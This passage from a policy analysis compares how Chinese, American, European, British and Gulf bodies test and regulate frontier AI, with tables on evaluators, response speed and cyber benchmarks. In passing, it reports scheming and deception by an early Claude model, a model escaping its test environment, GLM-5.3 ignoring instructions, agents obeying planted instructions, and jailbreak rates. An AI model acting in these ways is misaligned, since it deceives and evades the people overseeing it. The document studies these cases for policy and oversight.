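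At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and suggested that countries might recognise each other's test results. WG9's second plenary meeting of 2026, in May, drew more than 350 people from over 200 organisations and had 16 proposed national standards to discuss, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). None of TC260's published priorities for 2026 names biological weapons or loss of control, though the work on agents may partly cover loss of control. WG9 writes standards but does not run tests. If it added a dangerous-capability test to the filing standard, Zhou's laboratory would be subject to rules that Zhou had helped to write.

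### The evaluators compared

The staff and budget figures in the table are from 2024 or 2025 and are not strictly comparable because the bodies count different kinds of work.

| Body | Staff and money | Legal access to unreleased models | Severe risks it tests for | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | Over 100 technical staff, about £66 million a year | None, companies agree | Cyber, chemical and biological, loss of control | Many results with models named |
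| CAISI (US) | Up to $10 million from Congress in 2024 | None, companies agree | Cyber and biology | Results with models named, though officials reportedly ordered a pause in June 2026 |
| AI Office (EU) | Over 125 staff, most not testers | None in advance for its own tests, but strong powers once a model is on the market | Can cover all systemic risks | Little on its own testing |
| CnAISDA (China) | None of its own in late 2025 | None known | None itself | Statements and commitments |
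| Shanghai AI Laboratory | No separate figure for testing | None known | Weapons misuse, deception, autonomous AI research | A framework and some results |
| CAICT (China) | No separate figure for testing | None known | Loss of control and dangerous misuse, so far mostly planned | Mostly anonymous results |
| WG9 (China) | Over 200 organisations at its May meeting | None known | None itself | Standards, once adopted |

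Published evidence suggests that the US, EU and UK are better able to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, but that is partly because they usually publish their work and China's security ministries don't. The Asia Society finds no sign that China's technical institutes have ties to the security services as close as those of CAISI in the US. Close ties would let the institutes run classified tests, but a secret testing programme could exist without such ties.

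Chip shortages may also limit Chinese testing. Several people in the Chinese industry told Graylin that laboratories short of computing power are more likely to cut corners on safety. These people have an interest in saying so, because they want the United States to relax its export controls. Their claim is still plausible, because thorough tests of agents use a lot of computing power that a company could otherwise sell to customers.

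Much less is known about state testing in Russia, the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Russia has a voluntary check on values, G42 in the UAE has promised to test its own models, and the Saudi Data and AI Authority has a broad mandate. None of these is a public state programme for testing cyber, biological or loss-of-control risks. Any of the three countries could have such a programme without disclosing it, most likely run by its security services.

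### Evaluators outside the state

Places with divided regulation also have evaluators that are part of neither a government nor a developer. METR, in California, measures the length and difficulty of tasks that AI agents can complete on their own. Apollo Research, which began in London, tests whether models deceive their developers or pursue their own goals.

Outside evaluators' advice can matter even though it isn't binding. In 2025 Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic trained the model further before launching it, and published Apollo's advice. A less open company could have kept the advice private, or chosen an evaluator less likely to give it.

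Evaluators outside government may be legally independent of developers but still depend on them for access. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it got useful information about how OpenAI had trained the model, but under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published report. Having several evaluators helps, because a company that falls out with METR will look evasive if it also refuses Apollo and AISI.

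China has some independent testing. Concordia AI runs a public platform that tracks frontier risks in Chinese and foreign models, and launched a second version in July 2026. Some of its results are unflattering. In May, AI Safety in China reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Concordia AI also works with state-backed institutions and has no known right to see unreleased models. Its work shows that a centralised regime can tolerate published criticism of AI safety, at least from an organisation that officials find useful.

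### Would a power to compel access help?

In theory, a centralised state should be able to get deeper access than AISI, which can only ask for it. Chinese companies need clearance from the Cyberspace Administration to offer a public chatbot, so the agency could make clearance conditional on receiving a version without safeguards.

There is no public evidence that China uses its power to compel access to frontier models for testing, whereas the EU, where regulation is divided, has given the Commission a power to compel access. Such a power depends on what a government chooses to legislate and enforce, which both centralised and divided regimes can do.

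The main objection to relying on such a power is that access is of little use to a tester who lacks expertise or independence. Suppose that a model has a dangerous capability. For a warning to come out, the tester must get good enough access, find the capability and then report it honestly. If each step has some chance of success, the chances multiply. (The numbers here are invented to illustrate the point.)

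| Evaluator | Gets good access | Finds the capability | Reports it | Chance of a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled and independent, voluntary access | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| Skilled and independent, compulsory access | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Unskilled, compulsory access | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Skilled but tied to the developer, compulsory access | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.32 |

In this example, the skilled, independent evaluator with voluntary access does better than either weaker evaluator with full access. The power to compel access still helps, and it helps a good evaluator most. It raises the skilled evaluator's chance of producing a warning by 22 percentage points, while going from 0.7 to full access would add only about five points for the unskilled one.

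Compulsory access may also give testers less than they need, because a developer's engineers know which settings bring out a model's full abilities and can comply with an order without volunteering that information. Under voluntary access, a helpful company can stop cooperating just when it has something to hide. A law could guarantee a minimum level of access and leave room for closer cooperation with companies that want it.

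For Britain, such a law would protect AISI's work if a developer stopped cooperating. China's regulator has the power, but other bodies have much of the skill. The Cyberspace Administration could ask CAICT or the Shanghai AI Laboratory to run dangerous-capability tests as part of a filing. CAICT would probably be the better judge of companies' models because it doesn't compete with them, but it would first have to show that it can run the tests it has added to its benchmark.

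## Which regimes respond faster?

China imposed binding rules on chatbots 258 days after ChatGPT's release, while the EU took 976 days. But the Chinese rules deal mainly with content, and by December 2026 China had no binding duty aimed at frontier risks, while the US and the EU had each imposed one. After Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the UK published the first known official test and the US issued the first known binding order.

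### After ChatGPT

The numbers in brackets are days since OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The rules counted are those for general-purpose or generative models.

| | First official text | First binding duty | First enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 11 April 2023 (132) | 15 August 2023 (258) | Probably 2024 |
| EU | Parliament's amendments, 14 June 2023 (196) | 2 August 2025 (976) | Possible since 2 August 2026 (1,341), none announced |
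| US federal government | Executive order, 30 October 2023 (334) | 28 January 2024 (424), revoked in January 2025 | None known |
| California | Senate Bill 1047, February 2024 (434), later vetoed | 1 January 2026 (1,128) | None known |
| Russia | March 2026 (about 1,200) | Due 1 March 2027 (1,552) | Not yet possible |
| UK | None | None | None |
| UAE and Saudi Arabia | None known | None known | None known |

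China's response arguably began even earlier. Sheehan (2023), in *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, notes that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) finalised rules on "deep synthesis", its term for deepfakes and similar content, five days before ChatGPT came out. Those rules took effect in January 2023 and technically covered most generative AI, but the CAC decided that they didn't deal well enough with chatbots and started work on new ones.

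The ranking changes if only frontier duties count. President Biden's order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supplies, to make developers of the largest models report on their training and safety tests. The first reports were due within 90 days. This was probably the first binding frontier duty anywhere, and it came more than a year before the EU's. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than a year after the first reports were due. The US then had no binding duty of this kind until California's law took effect 346 days later.

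Counting voluntary promises would change the order again. On 21 July 2023, 25 days before China's measures took effect, seven American companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release, but there was no penalty for breaking these promises.

Italy was the first country to act against ChatGPT itself. On 30 March 2023, 12 days before the CAC published its draft, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. It could do this because it already had a privacy law to enforce.

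Chinese enforcement is harder to date, because local offices handle most cases and publish only some of them. Xinhua's *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026) gives ten example cases that the CAC released in September 2026, two of which involve generative AI. A Jiangsu company received a warning for running two websites that passed users' questions to several large models without the required security assessment. Officials took down a Sichuan company's mini-program (a small app inside WeChat) because it didn't label AI-generated content and had skipped an assessment. The stated concern in both cases was "content security", and neither case involved testing what a model could do.

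### How China softened its draft

The CAC's April 2023 draft was much stricter than the measures it issued that July.

| Subject | April draft | July measures |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Provider must ensure truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Provider must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Answers | Must be true and accurate | Provider must take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
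| After an unlawful answer | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Correct the problem, with no three-month limit |
| Users | Must give their real identity | Requirement dropped |
| Research and internal use | No clear exemption | Exempt unless offered to the public |
| Penalties | Fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where no other law applied | No fines of its own |

Nobody knew how to build a language model that met the April standard for accuracy, so some of the softening only made compliance possible. The CAC went beyond that when it exempted research and removed the fines. But it kept nearly all the political controls. Models still had to reflect "core socialist values", and providers of influential services still had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

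The pressure came from scholars, the search company Baidu and a weak economy. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Chinese scholars held roundtables and published proposed changes, many of which appeared in the final text. Baidu lobbied quietly. It had released a chatbot to invited users a month before the draft came out, and would have been among the first companies to break the rules. Economic growth had fallen to 3.1% in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023, the month before the CAC issued the final measures.

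According to the Carnegie Endowment, China's leaders tighten control when they think the country is ahead in technology, as in 2020–2022, and loosen it when they think it is behind. They concluded from ChatGPT that China was behind. On this account, the shock led Beijing to regulate sooner but more gently.

Drafts in other countries lost provisions too. New York's RAISE Act lost its ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, and Russia's AI bill lost most of its restrictions in four months. China differed mainly in how quickly it finished bargaining, publishing the final text 93 days after the draft.

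### Why the EU took longer, and what it postponed

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, so the EU had a bill ready when ChatGPT appeared. But the bill regulated AI according to its use, such as screening job applicants, and a general-purpose model has no single use. Parliament added duties for the makers of "foundation models" in June 2023. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding duties that November, partly to protect young European developers such as France's Mistral, and the negotiators settled on the present system in December.

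The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, day 610. Lawmakers gave companies another 366 days to prepare before the duties applied, while China gave them about a month. Without these waiting periods, the EU took 610 days and China 225, so the EU took 2.7 times as long as China rather than 3.8 times.

The Code of Practice was due on 2 May 2025, but the Commission published it on 10 July, 69 days late and only 23 days before the duties began. More than a thousand people and organisations took part in drafting it, and many wanted more time.

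The larger delay concerned high-risk products. In early July 2025, after dozens of European companies had asked for a two-year pause, a Commission spokesman ruled out a pause. But in November the Commission proposed delaying the rules for uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest, and the rules for AI inside regulated goods such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028. In 2026, Parliament and the member states accepted a delay.

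The Commission officially attributed the delay to unfinished technical standards and to several countries not yet having named the authorities that would enforce the rules, and both claims were true. Companies and the US government had also pressed for lighter regulation, and European leaders had become more worried about falling behind economically. The standards problem alone would have justified some delay, but it doesn't explain why the Commission changed its mind within five months.

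The delay did not affect the main duties on frontier developers, and the Commission gained its powers to enforce them on the planned date. Within the EU, then, the more centralised part of the system kept to its timetable. The developers' duties depend on one Code and one enforcer, while the delayed product rules needed dozens of standards and authorities in 27 countries.

### After Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* describes how the model found a 16-year-old flaw in the media software FFmpeg and, separately, escaped from a restricted test environment. Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public, but gave selected companies access through Project Glasswing to find and fix flaws in their own software.

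| Date in 2026 | Days after announcement | Response | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 23 at most | Britain's AISI publishes a test | Official test |
| After 22 April | 15 or more | California's emergency office issues a bulletin | Warning |
| 2 June | 56 | President Trump sets up pre-release testing | Voluntary |
| Early June | About 60 | Anthropic offers the EU access | Voluntary |
| June | 55 to 84 | The Five Eyes intelligence alliance warns of faster cyberattacks | Warning |
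| 12 June | 66 | The US Commerce Department restricts Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Binding order, lifted after 18 days |
| 17–20 July | 101 to 104 | Xi Jinping warns of loss of control at a conference in Shanghai | Political signal |
| 14 September | 160 | China issues AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Guidance |
| By 29 October | 205 at most | China introduces AI export controls | Binding, but on transfers abroad |

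Britain responded fastest, measured by the time to an official test or a binding duty. Its evaluator, AISI, tested Anthropic's Mythos with the company's cooperation before ministers had proposed any law. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* cites AISI's results as a reason to take Anthropic's warnings seriously. An outside test is particularly useful when a company calls its product too dangerous to sell, because that claim is also good publicity.

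California probably also issued its warning before the federal order. Cal OES's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* tells organisations in the state about the model's use for attack and defence, and about a 22 April report that unauthorised people had gained access to Mythos through an outside vendor. The office that helped issue this bulletin also receives developers' incident reports, but it has no power over the models.

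The Commerce Department issued its order only three days after Anthropic launched Mythos 5, but the danger had first been revealed in April. The order was also badly targeted. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reports that Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos kept the April preview, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was cut off. The EU lost this access within days, after negotiating for weeks to get it.

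Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that blocking a model just before release doesn't slow the development of more capable ones, and that shutting out allied safety institutes weakens the evidence everyone relies on. The second point is hard to dispute, since Britain's institute had already tested Mythos. The first is true, but slowing development is a lot to expect of an emergency order, and a few weeks' delay might still give defenders time to fix serious flaws.

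### What China did about Mythos

China could not test Anthropic's Mythos model. The European Conservative's *Anthropic Rejects Chinese Access to Restricted “Mythos” AI Model*, relaying The New York Times, reports that a representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access and was immediately refused. Chinese officials privately feared that Mythos could be used against their country, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by The Next Web. American and British testers, by contrast, could download Chinese models.

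Chinese companies worried too. Analysts at the consulting firm IDC, translated by ChinaTalk, pointed out that Chinese banks, energy companies and hospitals use much of the same software as Western ones. Glasswing members could fix newly found flaws early, while Chinese firms had to look for them on their own.

The first responses from China came from a sector regulator and a private company. By 21 June the financial regulator had issued 32 guidelines on the safe use of AI in banks and insurers, which Larry Catá Backer's blog reproduces. The guidelines may have had nothing to do with Mythos, since rules of this length usually take months to prepare. On 24 June the security company 360 launched what it called a Chinese Mythos, along with a defence alliance for important software and infrastructure companies. *周鸿祎：网络安全面临第二次“单向透明”，中国必须拥有自己的Mythos* (2026) reports the company's claim that the system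 had found 3,432 flaws, 105 of which regulators had confirmed.

By early July, Beijing was considering a national security law against the theft of AI technology, and officials had met Alibaba and ByteDance about restricting access (Zafar, 2026, *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft*). These measures would protect Chinese models from foreigners, but would not necessarily protect people from harm caused by the models.

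The clearest change of tone came at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, from 17 to 20 July. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that Xi's speech contained his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. Xi also called for new laws, risk-monitoring systems and emergency plans. The CAC released an initiative on governing AI agents. On 18 July the China AI Safety and Development Association held a closed-door session on testing and standards for frontier AI around critical infrastructure, according to Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026).

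None of these announcements is known to have required a developer to test a model for hacking skill. DigiChina contributor Kendra Schaefer, of the consultancy Trivium China, expected more capability testing before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish. But another contributor, Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, noted that China still put only modest requirements on foundation models and was unsure whether action would follow.

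So far Lu's caution looks justified. In September China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, cited Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. But Martin (2026) reports in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that the first of Chen's six warnings was about political security, including hostile forces using AI to spread rumours. The new governance framework, published a day after Chen's article, is not binding.

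The most concrete Chinese precaution that summer came from a developer, Z.ai. On 14 August the company announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). There is no sign that an official ordered the delay.

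Z.ai's announcement of GLM-5.3 is a fairer starting point for measuring China's response than the Mythos announcement, because Mythos was an American model and China had less reason to regulate its own developers until one of them came close to matching it. By 5 December, 113 days after Z.ai's announcement, China still had no binding frontier duty. The US issued its order 66 days after the Mythos announcement, but kept the restrictions for less than three weeks and has not replaced them with a lasting duty. Any American advantage in speed is therefore limited to one emergency decision.

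Russia, the UAE and Saudi Arabia are not known to have tested Mythos or issued orders because of it. Their security services may have acted privately.

### What made governments fast

Central authority explains speed less well than China's record alone would suggest. Of the four centralised regimes, the fastest took 258 days to impose a first binding duty, and at least one has imposed none. Even in China, Sheehan found no sign that Xi had personally directed the early AI rules. The rules lacked the uncompromising style of policies Xi is known to have shaped, and many provisions came from scholars and think tanks. It also isn't settled which Chinese body should lead on frontier safety. A July discussion on the Sinica Podcast left open whether the CAC, the economic planners or a new body "actually owns AI safety".

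The choice of legal instrument explains more of the difference in speed. The CAC can issue administrative measures with the agreement of a few ministries, but a national law has to go through the State Council and the legislature. The CAC finished its chatbot measures a month after the State Council announced that it would start preparing an AI law, which China still doesn't have. Priorities may explain the delay as much as procedure does, because leaders who wanted faster growth had a reason to put off the law.

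Administrative measures don't guarantee speed either. The CAC took about 126 days to move from draft to final text for recommendation algorithms in 2021, 301 days for deepfakes in 2022 and 93 days for chatbots in 2023. The same regulator used the same kind of rule each time, so much of the variation must come from how urgent the problem seemed and how much others objected. Statutes can also be quick, as when Russia went from a draft to a signed AI law between March and July 2026, though its parliament had little independent say.

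Existing controls made content rules much faster to introduce. China had built a registry of algorithms for its 2021 regulation, with security self-assessments and disclosures about training data, and the CAC could reuse it for chatbots. Its officials had also gained experience since their early meetings with companies, when they reportedly understood so little of the technical detail that engineers resorted to metaphors. Italy's regulator and the US Commerce Department similarly moved fast by using existing powers, over personal data and exports respectively. But a power created for another purpose can be a poor fit. The algorithm registry does not show whether a model can hack into a hospital's computers, and Commerce's order distinguished people by nationality instead of by what they might do with the model.

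This also explains some of the gap between content and frontier rules in China, because the CAC had a procedure ready only for content.

Having the leading developers at home gave Washington a company it could order to stop, while other governments found out how little control they had. Tom's Hardware reports that politicians in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands reacted to the June order by calling access to frontier models "critical infrastructure". But domestic developers also give a government a reason to hold back. Baidu helped to soften the Chinese measures, and Mistral had allies in Paris when the EU was negotiating its Act.

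Britain is the main exception, because it produced the first official test of Mythos even though it could not command any leading American developer and had no law to enforce. It had set up a testing team, AISI, in 2023 and kept it testing models, mostly from foreign companies. AISI published its first tests of frontier models in May 2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT came out, but by April 2026 it could publish tests of a new model in less than a month.

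## Are models from centralised regimes safer in practice?

Published tests suggest that Chinese models are less capable of causing severe harm than the best American ones, but easier to misuse. American developers have also published much more about their safety work than Chinese developers. The evidence that centralisation explains these differences is much weaker. Russia, the UAE and Saudi Arabia add little to the comparison because none of them has built a frontier model.

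A model can be safe because it can't write a working cyberattack, or because it can but refuses. Inability is the more reliable protection while it lasts, since no jailbreak can bring out a skill the model lacks. But this protection disappears as the developer catches up, and a developer that has relied on it may then have no good safeguards ready.

### A risk index from Beijing

The broadest comparison comes from Concordia AI, whose Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tests models from leading Chinese and foreign developers. It covers cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. In each area, a Risk Index combines a model's dangerous capabilities with the strength of its safeguards.

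An index of this kind can rank a weak model as riskier than a strong one. Suppose, for simplicity, the index is a capability score multiplied by the share of harmful requests the model answers. A model with a capability of 80 that answers 5% of them scores 4, while a model with a capability of 50 that answers 40% scores 20. This ranking is sensible for public chatbots, but a thief who stole both models' weights would find the stronger one more useful.

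Concordia AI's early results, in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, showed the highest risk index on record rising over a year by 31% for cyber offence, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. The indices for OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low in all four areas. Those for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax spiked early, but their cyber scores later fell. China had no binding rule on cyber capabilities at the time, so the companies probably made that improvement voluntarily.

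Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform in Shanghai on 19 July 2026. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Changes to the tests between versions could explain part of the increase. Either way, the finding is a warning about models in general and does not rank countries.

Concordia AI is based in Beijing and works with state-backed institutions, so it has little to gain from rating American models as the safest. This makes its early ranking more believable than the same result from an American tester.

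The Shanghai AI Laboratory also tests Chinese and foreign models, although it has a conflict of interest because it develops models itself. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (February 2026) added experiments on agents that go wrong as they expand their own memory and tools, and on models that try to copy themselves with limited resources. Few governments' testers have published work on either problem.

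### What American officials found

CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing body, published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the Chinese models were behind on performance, cost and security. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely to obey malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in their task.

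CAISI separately tested whether models repeated Communist Party narratives that it considered inaccurate or misleading. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many as the American models did. In a later test, published in December 2025, CAISI scored models on how often they agreed with the Party's talking points. The US government competes with China and so has an interest in such results, but they fit what Chinese law requires. DeepSeek apparently put much more effort into political answers than into resisting jailbreaks, and Chinese officials check political answers far more closely.

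CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered capabilities but not safeguards. CAISI (2026) rated the model at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. On this scale, 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, so the 460-point gap multiplies them by about 14. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI had committed to the benchmarks beforehand, so it could not select those that made DeepSeek look worst.

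The July report on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 examines cyber skills more closely. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. CTF-Archive consists of hacking puzzles.

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57% | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38% | 48% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21% | 39% |
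| DeepSeek V4 Pro | – | 32% (estimate) |

Moonshot's Kimi K3 later scored 32% on ExploitBench in the joint test by UK AISI and CAISI. In 41 attempts, it never achieved the most serious outcome, which is running an attacker's own code on the target. The most capable models did so in 20 of 41 attempts on average.

GLM-5.2 had better defences than one might expect from the DeepSeek results. CAISI tried 31 publicly known ways of hijacking an agent through its emails, calendar or documents, and none worked. Automated attacks designed for each model needed more attempts to succeed against GLM-5.2 than against other open-weight models, though fewer than against closed American models. Known jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. Z.ai had published no results of its own on hijacking, cyber skills or safeguards, so outsiders learned most of this from the US government.

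### Four views of GLM-5.3

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, is the best test so far of how a Chinese developer handles a dangerous capability, because Z.ai itself warned about the model's hacking skill. The company held back the weights for two weeks in August 2026. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly giving safety as the reason for such a delay.

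Z.ai screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training changes the weights, so a downloaded copy lacks the screening and monitoring.

In September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of cases. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes directly with GLM-5.3's developer and has a commercial interest in showing that closed models are safer. They acknowledged that GLM-5.3 could also help defenders, and cited CAISI's separate finding that it was the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

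Two other testers' results support the concern about GLM-5.3's capabilities. The security firm Irregular found that the model completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Japan is an American ally, but it has no leading developer to protect.

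The evidence about GLM-5.3's capabilities therefore comes from several testers with different interests, while the 64–100% figure comes from one competitor. If that figure is roughly right, the two-week delay did little to prevent misuse, though it may have given software companies some time to prepare.

### Russian and Gulf models

There is much less evidence on Russia, the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and most of it does not address how safe their models are in practice. The foreign models on NIST's list of CAISI evaluations are Chinese.

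The most specific published findings on GigaChat and YandexGPT concern politics and don't show whether either model would help someone attack, for example, a power station. Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Sovereign Intelligence* reports that both models evade questions about the status of Crimea and about war crimes such as those in Bucha. Some Russian politicians, including former president Dmitry Medvedev, still complain that the models are too liberal. The centre is a Ukrainian advocacy group, so its interpretation is not neutral, but anyone can easily check the evasions.

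Soon after K2 Think, a reasoning model from Abu Dhabi's AI university and G42, was released in September 2025, the security firm Adversa AI reported that it had jailbroken the model within hours. It used the reasoning that K2 Think displayed to users, which revealed clues about the model's safeguards. This was a quick attack by a company that sells AI security, and it can't be compared with CAISI's tests. There seems to be no similarly detailed outside account of dangerous capabilities in the UAE's Falcon models or Saudi Arabia's ALLaM.

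### Who kept the Seoul promises

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 allow a fairer comparison of conduct, because companies from both kinds of regime made the same promise. The table shows how many signatories had published a safety framework by December 2025, according to METR's list, with Google DeepMind included under its American parent company.

| Home country | Signatories | Published a framework |
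|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 9 |
| South Korea | 2 | 1 |
| Canada | 1 | 1 |
| France | 1 | 0 |
| UAE | 2 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 0 |

Among the regimes compared here, nine of 12 signatories in plural regimes published a framework, against one of five in centralised regimes. If the type of regime made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 6% of the time. The evidence is weaker than this figure suggests, because companies in the same country copy each other and face the same pressures.

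American law did not cause this gap, because the American frameworks came out before California passed Senate Bill 53. Legislation may have improved them since. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Some of these frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

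In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed domestic commitments that closely followed the Seoul text, according to AI Frontiers. An industry alliance linked to the industry ministry organised the pledge. A slightly stronger version followed in July 2025, but DeepSeek was not among the signatories.

Published test results are rarer still. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis found safety results for 31 of the 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, and that only nine had results by launch. SecurityLab.ru's *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (2026) adds that results for another 16 models were published after release, with a median delay of 42 days. Only three of the documents published by launch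 covered cyber or biological capabilities.

These percentages make the record look a little worse than it is, because the count goes back to 2021, when safety reports were rare everywhere, and includes small updates to old models, which may not need a new report. But major releases lack published results too, including 93% of the reasoning models. The companies may have run tests privately. A comparison with American companies would need the same count for them.

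A published framework does not prove that a company's models are safe. Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that developers still decide for themselves what "safe" means, which tests are conclusive and when to stop testing. Nine American frameworks show that the companies are more open, and give outsiders something to hold them to, but a company with no published framework could in principle be more careful.

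### Safety as compliance

Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 for the Asia Society, got the impression that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a government requirement rather than their own research priority. Developers followed the rules and already found them burdensome. People close to the regulators told Graylin that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information (Graylin and colleagues).

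In the same report, Paul Triolo saw a large change in thinking since the previous year's conference, with more attention to cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Graylin and Triolo may both be right, since Triolo was mostly describing research institutes and Graylin was describing companies. Both relied on conversations at a conference, which are reasonable evidence of attitudes but poor evidence of what engineers do before a release.

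Some companies have started to do more than the rules require. Z.ai's delay is one example. In October, Concordia AI's newsletter reported that ByteDance had set up a new safety department and that Moonshot was curbing Kimi's use for cyber offence. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), an opinion column, argues that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a side issue.

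Treating safety as compliance is not necessarily bad. Companies that follow instructions carefully would probably also follow an instruction to test for dangerous capabilities, and Chinese models' political answers show how much a binding rule can change a product. But such companies have little reason to look for dangers the state hasn't mentioned. State ownership could add to the problem. According to Graylin, DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, and its valuation rests partly on the expectation that the state will underwrite its success. An official who delayed one of its models might therefore harm a state investment.

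### Who has stopped a release

Official interventions against AI services have mostly been about privacy or content. The table lists the main known cases alongside decisions that companies made themselves.

| Case | Who acted | Main reason | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2023 | Italian data protection authority | Privacy | Blocked for about a month |
| DeepSeek, January 2025 | Italian data protection authority | Privacy | Ordered to stop processing Italians' data |
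| Two small Chinese services, 2026 | Local cyberspace offices | Content, missing assessments | One warning, one removal |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | US Commerce Department | Cyber misuse | Restricted for 18 days |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | OpenAI, at the US government's request | Cyber misuse | Limited release for 12 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic | Cyber misuse | Selected partners only |
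| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Z.ai | Cyber misuse | Weights delayed for two weeks |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI | Safety concerns | Shelved |

Officials are known to have held back a model because of severe harm only twice, both times in the US and both times briefly. The Chinese record is probably incomplete, because the published filing notices leave out refusals. A model could be refused for anything from a missing keyword list to a dangerous capability.

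Plural regimes don't always enforce their own rules either. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* reports that the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, argued in the summer that SpaceXAI may have broken California's law by not publishing transparency documents around the release of Grok 4.5. California does not appear to have announced a penalty.

The clearest example of restraint by a company came in September 2026, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

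No official is known to have ordered OpenAI to shelve the model, but the threat of government action may have had some influence on what looks like pure self-restraint. California can penalise a large developer for breaking its own published framework, and the Commerce Department had taken two of Anthropic's models off the market three months earlier. OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason, since an unsafe model could drive away business customers.

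### What outsiders can see inside American companies

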